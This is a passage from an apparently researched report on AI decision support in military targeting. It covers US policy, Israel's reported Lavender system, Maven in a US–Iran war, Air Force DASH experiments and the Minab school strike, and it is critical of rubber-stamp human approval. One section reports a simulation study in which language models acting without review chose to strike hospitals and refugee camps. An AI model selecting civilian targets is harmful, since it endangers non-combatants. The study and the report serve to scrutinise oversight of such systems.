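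Article 36 and the State Department agreed that a reflexive button press was not good enough, but they disagreed about who should decide what was. Article 36 wanted an international obligation that states could hold each other to, while the United States wanted each government to judge its own weapons through testing and legal review, guided by the existing law of war. The American term, "appropriate," is so flexible that it is hard to say what would violate it, though American negotiators could fairly reply that Article 36's term, "meaningful," had no settled definition either.

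The US paper also suggests, optimistically, that automating basic tasks could improve operators' judgements by giving them more time to understand the wider situation. That is possible, but commanders may prefer to use the time to attack more targets, as they would under the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A later US paper (2019) added that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties and make possible violations easier to investigate. Records would help investigators only if they showed what the operator saw and how long the operator spent on it.

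### The principles of 2020 and the declaration of 2023

Two sets of commitments reach further than the directive because they cover military AI in general. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which the Department of Defense later wrote into the revised directive:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
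| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data sources |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and undergoes testing within them throughout its life |
| Governable | People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |

The 2020 principles apply to a system that nominates targets as much as to a missile. But their standard for "traceable" is weaker than the one officers promised for MITCH in 1996. MITCH would have displayed the evidence behind every conclusion. A developer could meet the 2020 standard with good documentation and still leave an analyst with no quick way to see why the software had flagged a particular truck.

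In November 2023, the US State Department published a new version of its February political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which other states could endorse. Its background text explicitly includes decision-support systems. Under the declaration, states should, among other measures, train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. By the Congressional Research Service's count, 58 states had endorsed the declaration by late November 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states comply.

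### One target, from the first image to the strike

To see where the different rules apply, suppose American forces are looking for rocket launchers and their software finds a truck that might be a launcher.

1. *Training.* Developers train a model on labelled images and choose how confident it must be before it flags a vehicle. The 2020 principles require testing for this use. Directive 3000.09 does not apply if the model is separate from any weapon.
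2. *Detection.* The software combines a satellite image with an intercepted radio signal and flags the truck as a probable launcher. The principles still apply, but they do not specify how much evidence it needs.
3. *Nomination.* An analyst looks at the truck and proposes it as a target. The law of war now matters directly, because the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
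4. *Ranking.* The software places the truck above 30 other targets and suggests a missile. If this function were part of the weapon, the directive's rules on design, testing and training would cover it. In separate command software, they do not.
5. *Approval.* A commander, with advice from a lawyer, decides whether to attack. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rules of engagement may be stricter.
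6. *Strike.* The missile flies to the truck. The directive requires testers to have tried the missile in realistic conditions and the service to have trained its operators. There is no senior review, because a person selected the target.

If the commander had instead sent the missile to search the area and attack any launcher it found, the weapon would be autonomous, and three senior officials would have had to approve it twice.

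Suppose the truck is carrying water pipes. The mistake occurs at the second step, where the rules are most general. The missile, which has been through the strictest testing, works correctly but hits the wrong truck. The law of war still requires the commander to verify the target, so there is no legal vacuum. But that duty depends on what is feasible, and the software strongly influences how much time and information the commander has.

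The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. In this example the software does most of the identifying, but it does not count as selecting the target because a person approves the result. Semi-autonomous weapons may likewise find, identify and rank possible targets as long as an operator decides which to select. An operator's approval is thus a reason to exempt a system from senior review, even if the operator approves recommendations reflexively, a practice American diplomats criticised in 2018. The 2023 revision made the boundary more explicit by adding "systems that are not weapon systems" to the directive's list of exclusions.

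The Pentagon had some reason to limit the directive's scope, since command software also plans fuel deliveries and displays the weather, and senior officials cannot review every update to a map. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that propose people or objects for attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, proposes treating software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that commands armed drones by itself, but would still leave out software that waits for approval.

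### The Gospel and Lavender

The war in Gaza brought this gap to public attention. In November 2023 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, together with the Hebrew site Local Call, that Israel's military was using an AI system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. The military had publicly described the system that month, saying it quickly produced recommendations for an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification.

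A match of this kind is good evidence only if analysts identify the target independently. If they accept whatever the software recommends, the match will be perfect even when the targets are wrong.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-supported target centre produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. In this case, the military seems to have used much of the time that automation saved to find more targets.

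Abraham's second report, in April 2024, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender, a system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members to find people with similar traits, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, the officers said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

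The officers alleged that staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the military then let officers use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and adding nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Other software tracked men marked as targets and signalled when they went home, where many of the strikes took place. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the military accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

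If the 90% figure held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Since the armed groups' fighters are men, checking the target's sex would catch a mistake only when the person was a woman, and a man who had inherited a militant's phone would pass. More time would not have helped much unless the officer also opened the intelligence, so the lack of evidence was as serious as the lack of time.

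Directive 3000.09 does not bind Israel, but it would have made little difference to an American version of the system. It would have required senior review for a weapon that picked out people by itself, but not for a program that listed people for an officer to approve. Article 36's elements are more demanding. An officer with 20 seconds and no view of the evidence can stop an attack but lacks the information to know when to do so. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the least demanding form of being in the loop.

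### What the military replied, and what remains unknown

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is a militant. It said the system in the reports was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions in international law.

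The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a database that ranks people could look like a reference tool to one person and a target list to another, depending on how the unit used it. The denial that any software tried to identify militants is harder to accept, because the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described using machine learning to find unknown members of an armed group from the known ones in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023.

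The reply about directives does not settle what happened, because reviewers could have spent only 20 seconds on a check despite a written rule. The allegations are also hard to verify, since the officers were anonymous and outsiders have not seen the lists, the accuracy test or any log of how long reviewers spent on each name. Nobody has established how many strikes began with a Lavender score, how many units worked as the officers described, or whether the test sample counted people with loose ties to Hamas as correct identifications. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still referred only to fears that AI tools had contributed to the deaths of innocent people.

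The software's effect is also hard to separate from that of the orders around it. According to the officers, commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept and whether to bomb homes. Under those orders, even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected a militant's family or neighbours. Automation could still have increased the harm by supplying far more names than human analysts would have, but nobody has published the data needed to estimate by how much.

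Two days after the Lavender report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets, and objected to leaving decisions about whole families' lives to algorithms. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain, a broader subject than the autonomous weapons diplomats had been discussing in Geneva for ten years.

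## AI command systems in use and under test, 2025 and 2026

In 2026, the US military moved to make the Maven Smart System standard equipment. In a letter on 9 March, during the American war with Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a *program of record*, which gives it its own stable funding in the military's long-term budget. Reuters saw the letter, and Newsmax carried its report as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Feinberg expected the change to take effect by the end of September. He also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, to the Pentagon's AI office, and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir, the main supplier.

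The change of overseer fits Maven's expansion beyond image analysis. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025.

### From a detection to an approved strike

Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Palantir demonstrations described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. These sources include satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images search the pictures for vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. On the screen, a yellow box marks a possible target, and a blue outline marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone.

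Analysts decide which detections to put forward as targets. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which aircraft or other platform should attack each target, and with what munition. A commander approves or rejects the strike. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

The analyst is usually better placed than the commander to catch a wrong identification, because the analyst can compare the yellow box with the image beneath it. By the time the proposal reaches the commander, it also includes a location, a priority and a weapon, and looks more certain than the original detection was.

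The colours make the screen quick to read, but a missing colour is ambiguous. A building without a blue outline may be a permitted target or a protected site that nobody has entered in the database. Commanders in DARPA's experiments of the 2000s faced a similar ambiguity and mistook unsearched areas of the map for empty ones.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, was Maven's largest test. Officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said it had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day on average (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

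These totals show that the military can run a very large air campaign with Maven. They are much weaker evidence of what Maven contributed, because planners would have listed many Iranian bases and missile sites before the war, and the US Air Force struck large numbers of targets in earlier wars without Maven. Neither total comes with a count of wrong identifications, and the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab made that omission hard to ignore.

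The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At the war's average rate, that would be enough for nearly three days of strikes. Aircraft, munitions and approval time therefore probably limited the campaign more than the supply of recommendations did. If so, commanders could have spent much of the time Maven saved checking targets more thoroughly, without slowing the bombing. Officials have not said how long reviewers spent on each target.

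### From targeting to logistics

The war also brought Maven new users. At the conference that Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps had limited it to certain units on the Pentagon's secret network, but under an agreement that began on 1 October, anyone in the service can get an account on any network they are cleared to use. Marines also file their situation reports through a Maven application, which replaced a manual process.

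By September, Stanley was promoting Maven for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data, according to Executive Gov. He said the war had shown that the department needed a better view of its munitions stocks. He told Harper's conference that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting supply data back to the factory, which it would need to do for a war of 90 or 180 days.

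Logistics may be the easier problem for the software. As with FRESH, the Navy's ship-readiness system of the 1980s, the data mostly concern the military's own equipment, and people can check them by counting the missiles in a warehouse. An error about stocks can still affect targeting if the software recommends a munition that the unit has run out of.

Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the same figure. The 1996 "Man in the Chair" study sought this change when it complained of a commander with seven computers on his desk. Using one system saves staff from merging pictures by hand, but commanders lose the warning they used to get when systems conflicted.

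### DASH: testing one decision at a time

Maven recommends a weapon for a target. The US Air Force has been testing software that drafts larger parts of the plan, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers from private companies and the Air Force get about two weeks in an unclassified building in Las Vegas to write a tool. *Air battle managers*, who direct aircraft and other forces in combat, then use the tool in a simulated battle.

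The experiments are based on a scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the scheme, says he wants software to do most of the computation and leave people more time for moral judgement and creative solutions. Each experiment in 2025 tested one decision. The table gives the results the Air Force announced.

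| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons and other assets to a target | Draft complete courses of action |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations 16 times faster | Under 1 minute, against about 19 |
| Options | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many solutions | More than people produced |
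| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors similar to people's, though some plans would not work | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% of people's |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1, in which five development teams worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first fought a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone, and was seven times as fast. The crews' practice in the first run favoured the software, but practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain in speed.

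If the software has the same error rate as people but produces three times as many solutions, it also produces three times as many wrong ones, which someone has to find.

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* compares the AI's intended role to that of a staff officer who drafts plans but has no authority to order an attack. Human staff officers also make mistakes, but they rarely give the commander hundreds of options at once.

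In DASH 2, the next experiment, two companies each used software to generate more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The software ranked the solutions, often with reasons, so that a battle manager could start at the top. One participant, Senior Airman Besner Carranza, said the unaided process took about ten minutes and was difficult because so many tasks arrived together.

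Officers gave different accounts of the software's speed. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, put the gain at 16 times. The two officers were probably measuring different things, and neither figure includes the time a person would need to check the plans properly.

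Claude added that some of the plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of proposing infrared-guided weapons without properly considering conditions such as cloud, which can block their sensors. The tools also failed to recognise certain messages. Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised the share of workable recommendations from one company from about 70% to more than 90%.

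That is good news for the developers, who had only two weeks, but it also shows the person checking that errors come in groups. If a tool offers 300 options and 30% share a flaw, 90 of them are wrong in the same way. Ranking the options does not solve this, because software that ignores cloud when writing a plan will probably ignore it when ranking the plan.

The scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, which most of the battle managers did not know well. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said this made him consider using a satellite where he would normally have risked an aircraft. He also said he lacked the training to fully use other services' systems. The software may therefore be most useful for unfamiliar systems, where users are also least able to tell whether it is right.

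Seven development teams took part in DASH 3, with American, Canadian and British operators. The tools had to plan a series of actions, including the route, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. In *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an Air Force release on DVIDS, Ohlund says the best tool's plans were workable 97% of the time and the team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that AI models sometimes invent.

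In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the gap between 97% and 48%. The organisers gave operators an hour to work on problems outside their normal training. Both the people and the software worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, with unclassified approximations of real weapons data. People under pressure forgot what they had read. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative passages so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for real operations.

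The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general, when it would be fairer to use the average tool or the best human team. Weather had caused errors in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully model it, so human controllers introduced events such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the earlier problem.

The release on DASH 3 gives separate results for the software and for people, but none for the two together. The most useful figure for human supervision would be the share of workable plans that people approved after reviewing the software's suggestions. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using it as a draft is sensible if the operator has time to find what is wrong or missing.

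### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, MASH, which combined tools from the earlier sprints. According to Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, Ohlund reported faster decisions and more options, but the analysis was still under way in July.

Accuracy matters more when tools are linked, because each one works from the output of the one before. If software handled all 13 battle-management decisions, each tool was right 97% of the time, and errors were independent, the chance of completing the chain without an error would be 0.97¹³, or about 67%. People could catch some of the errors between steps, but every check would reduce the time saved.

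Limits on authority can also slow decisions. In *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reports that, according to Ohlund, air battle managers are not authorized to order space or cyber operations. If a tool proposes jamming a satellite link, they have to send the proposal to someone who can approve it, and that person's decision may take longer than all the software's work.

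In a later sprint, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory concluded that good human-machine teaming can free up an operator's mental resources, but it gives no figures. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, states that researchers had already collected workload data in DASH 2. Operators' comments have mostly been positive, but they are a poor measure of workload, since a crew may feel less busy because it is checking less.

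Ohlund expects the human role to change as the tools improve. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he describes a human in the loop as someone who helps to create the decision. With a human *on* the loop, the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Usually, "on the loop" means that the machine acts unless somebody stops it. Under the usual definitions, both of Ohlund's arrangements keep the person in the loop, so either would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop.

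### What language models and agents add

The expert systems of the 1980s needed specialists to write thousands of rules. A *language model*, which learns from enormous amounts of text, can work directly from a commander's written instructions, summarise reports and draft orders. An *agent* is a program that divides a goal into steps and uses other software to carry them out. Agents are now often built around a language model. At the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) panel *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), the retired general Kimberly Crider said such agents interpret intent, generate options and coordinate actions at machine speed.

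Reading documents is probably the most widespread use of these systems. According to officials cited by Terrill, the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day, which would take 12,000 people reading 500 pages each. Much of this material would otherwise go unread, so even an imperfect summary can be useful.

Planning is another use. A Google manager on the AFA panel suggested using the company's Gemini model in the 72-hour cycle in which air headquarters prepare their orders. Staff spend much of that cycle copying data between documents. In Thunderforge, a Pentagon project begun in March 2025, developers are building agents for the US commands in Europe and the Pacific that draft operational plans and then test them in automated wargames.

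These systems can fail in several ways:

- A model may invent a fact. Ohlund warned that this is a particular risk when a model has not learned military jargon and acronyms. Restricting it to a set of documents that people have verified reduces the risk.
- A summary may leave out a doubt. If an informant "may have seen" a launcher and the summary mentions "a launcher", the commander gets a firmer report than the informant gave.
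- An agent may build on its own mistake. Research reviewed by Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found that small early errors can spread through the later steps of a long task.

The reasons given for a recommendation don't necessarily expose such errors. In DASH 2, the software's explanations gave battle managers more confidence, but a language model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. To be traceable, a recommendation needs a link to the original report, so that the user can see the words "may have seen".

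### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models choose targets when nobody reviews their choices. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in their ordinary public versions. The experiment worked as follows:

1. One model played all six countries in an invented crisis that involved an air war.
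2. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes.
3. The software summarised what had happened and gave the summary to every country before the next turn.
4. Each model went through this 30 times, with ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

The list included five civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp, and five *dual-use* targets, such as a power station or railway station. Dual-use targets serve both civilians and armed forces and may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

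| Model | Civilian targets struck per run | Runs with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

A run allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the maximum. A system that makes thousands of choices will eventually make a rare one, so a low rate per action still led to an unlawful strike in most of Llama's runs.

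Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on three real attacks on similar places. A bridge counted as 5 and a residential area as 221. Average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test of each model would have missed this escalation.

Gemini and Llama differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. GPT-4o's number was not clearly different from either, though it struck a civilian target in significantly fewer runs than Llama. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes.

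Developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones, so the rates are out of date. The setting was also artificial, because a real planning tool would not normally offer a hospital as an option, and a person would review its choices. Drinkall acknowledges that the casualty figures are rough. The study is a proof of concept and does not predict how military versions would behave.

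Drinkall's more lasting finding is that models given identical instructions chose different targets. This matters when the Pentagon changes supplier. Maven was still using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2026, although the company had by then fallen out with the Pentagon over safety limits. In October 2026, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the military had already replaced Claude without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Users may have noticed no interruption, but the new models could still summarise evidence or rank options differently, and finding out would take tests like Drinkall's on the complete system.

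### Training people and updating models

Much of the training the services have described teaches people to use the software. The Marine Corps held a Maven summit in August 2026, put training materials on a secure website and asked each command to appoint someone to lead its adoption. According to Henley, the DASH 1 tools needed minimal training. That makes them easier to introduce, but learning to operate a tool takes much less time than learning to recognize when its plan is wrong. John Hawley drew this distinction for Patriot crews.

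At the AFA panel, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, proposed teaching users judgement by introducing AI in narrow decisions first, so that they could compare its inputs with its outputs and ask whether they would have decided the same way. He argued that if the task becomes too complex too soon, people lose the intuition they need to make that comparison.

He compared the process to how drivers learn to trust a navigation app after ignoring its advice and getting stuck in traffic. The comparison works for tasks with quick feedback, such as finding a refuelling aircraft, but less well for judging an enemy's intentions, because a commander who rejects a warning may not find out for months whether it was right.

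DASH crews got useful practice in challenging the software. They sat beside the developers, pointed out bad recommendations and watched the tools improve. They also fought at least one scenario without AI, which gave them some of the manual practice that Hawley recommended. But DVIDS presents the steady growth of operators' trust as a success, much as the 1996 study did for MITCH. A better test would be to plant errors in the recommendations and count how many the crews caught. The Air Force's releases on DASH 1 and DASH 3 do not mention such a test.

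Updating the models raises other problems. Each time the Pentagon sends out new algorithms for Maven, Stanley said, the units that receive them rework their procedures. Training models on classified data is harder, because the Pentagon may not do it in commercial data centres. Mazol called the shortage of secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres.

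The Air Force wants to update the software on its uncrewed combat aircraft even faster. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, told the AFA panel that he needed to be able to do this overnight or between flights, which would mean sending data from each mission back to the developers quickly. When another panellist suggested that AI agents could write the updates, Helfrich welcomed the idea but insisted that no update may take the decision to use lethal force away from a person.

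Frequent updates fix errors sooner, but operators' knowledge of the system also goes out of date faster. Soldiers who had learned that Maven's older models missed tanks in snow knew when to doubt them. An overnight update may remove that weakness and introduce another, so crews need to know what changed.

### NATO, Ukraine and China

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Allies can share a picture of the battlefield more easily when they use the same software. But if an American and a European headquarters rely on the same model, their agreement about a target adds little evidence that the target is correct.

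Ukraine's own system, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites and people on a shared digital map. Beginning in 2022, the United States also gave Ukraine target coordinates produced with Maven. A Ukrainian officer who receives a coordinate may not have the secret images or intercepts behind it. The officer can send a drone to look, which is a better check than most supervisors in this history have had, but the target may have moved by the time the drone arrives.

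China's armed forces have studied Maven closely. In October 2026, 中国军网, the website of their official newspaper, published Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). The article credits Maven with breaking down data barriers between the services and cutting the time from detection to strike to minutes.

They also write that jamming, cover in cities and camouflage noticeably reduce the system's accuracy, and that the volume of output can overload commanders during intense fighting. They add that storing so much secret data in one place creates a security risk, and that allies' data laws make sharing across borders fragile.

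Zhang and Li give no measurements, and a Chinese military newspaper has reasons to stress American weaknesses. Still, the article indicates where a capable opponent might attack such a system. Jamming would block some of the sensors that could expose a decoy, and many decoys would give commanders more detections than they had time to check.

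## Whether human approval amounts to control: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

Officials and their critics agree that a person approves the strikes Maven helps American forces plan, but they disagree about how much control that approval provides. The argument became urgent on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab.

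### The case for fast decisions by people

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a Senate committee the official position that spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in reaching them.

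In a video message quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said AI tools sorted vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, he also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

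There is a good case for this position. Much of the work that Maven speeds up is copying and forwarding, which never involved judgement. Speed can also save lives, because a missile launcher destroyed before it fires can't kill anyone. And people make terrible mistakes without AI recommendations, as the crew of USS Vincennes did in 1988. A defence official claimed that Maven offers civilians a "better layer of protection" than the Pentagon's specialist staff did, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. That could be true if the software checked every target against a list of protected sites when people had time to check only some, but the official gave no figures.

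The argument from speed is strongest for targets that move. It is much weaker for buildings, which planners can examine months before a war.

### What happened at Minab

A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead at the school, including 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not published it. The most detailed account comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Many other news stories repeat this account, so their agreement does not confirm it. The officials described a series of failures:

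1. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018.
2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. The database went on listing the site as a Guard facility.
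3. The site went into Maven with other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had taken hours to prepare such lists in earlier wars. Maven condensed much of this work into minutes.
4. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this.
5. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

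The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said this shortened the time for finalising targets. They blamed an accumulation of small decisions, including too much reliance on AI, rather than a single catastrophic one.

According to this account, Maven processed and recommended the site, and some people relied on it for a check it did not make. Nothing published shows that a vision model mistook the school for a military building, or that software chose the target without human involvement. The known error was an outdated database entry, which could have misled planners in earlier wars too. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

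The software may still have made the old error more dangerous by presenting it as a ranked recommendation. Whether this happened at Minab depends on what the reviewers saw and how long they spent on it, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) presents this as his own assessment. Even if he is right, that does not settle the dispute, because critics do not doubt that somebody gave approval.

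Traceability would have helped only in part, because it lets a user trace only the evidence that the software used. A reviewer who opened the record might have seen how old the classification was, but the record could not have led them to the analyst's remarks, which were in another system.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies. This suggests that the check that staff had expected from Maven was technically feasible, though nobody has published how many errors the new function finds or misses.

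The UN mission, whose report is not binding, went further than the Pentagon officials. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. News reports differ on which crime it found. EconoTimes quotes a finding of attacking a civilian object, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a finding of launching indiscriminate attacks, which also covers a second strike.

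The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth on 13 October when the Pentagon would release its findings. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The findings had apparently not appeared by early December.

### The reviewers who were missing

The specialists who did not see the Minab site belonged to a programme the Pentagon had set up in 2022, after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Their reviews included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, judging whether non-combatants were present and suggesting less risky ways to attack. The reviews were not compulsory but had become routine.

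In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) published a review of the programme, which had 11 objectives divided into 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but none was complete by the deadline of September 2025. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed major changes. Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped funding the programme's database, ended meetings of its steering committee, and lost or reassigned many of its staff.

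The inspectors concluded that the department might fail to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. They recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one.

According to the review, the cuts were only partly to blame. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign the offices responsible for each action. A fully staffed programme might still have been behind schedule in 2026. But the cuts were severe. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

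The loss of the database also mattered after the strikes. The database had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025, five months before the war. The Intercept (2026) links its loss to a statement by the top commander in the Iran war, who said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

At a House hearing two days after the review's date, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told him the department was breaking the law.

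In this dispute, senior military commanders share humanitarians' concern for protecting civilians. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the civilian protection programme intact. In August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partially restoring it.

### When approval is a formality

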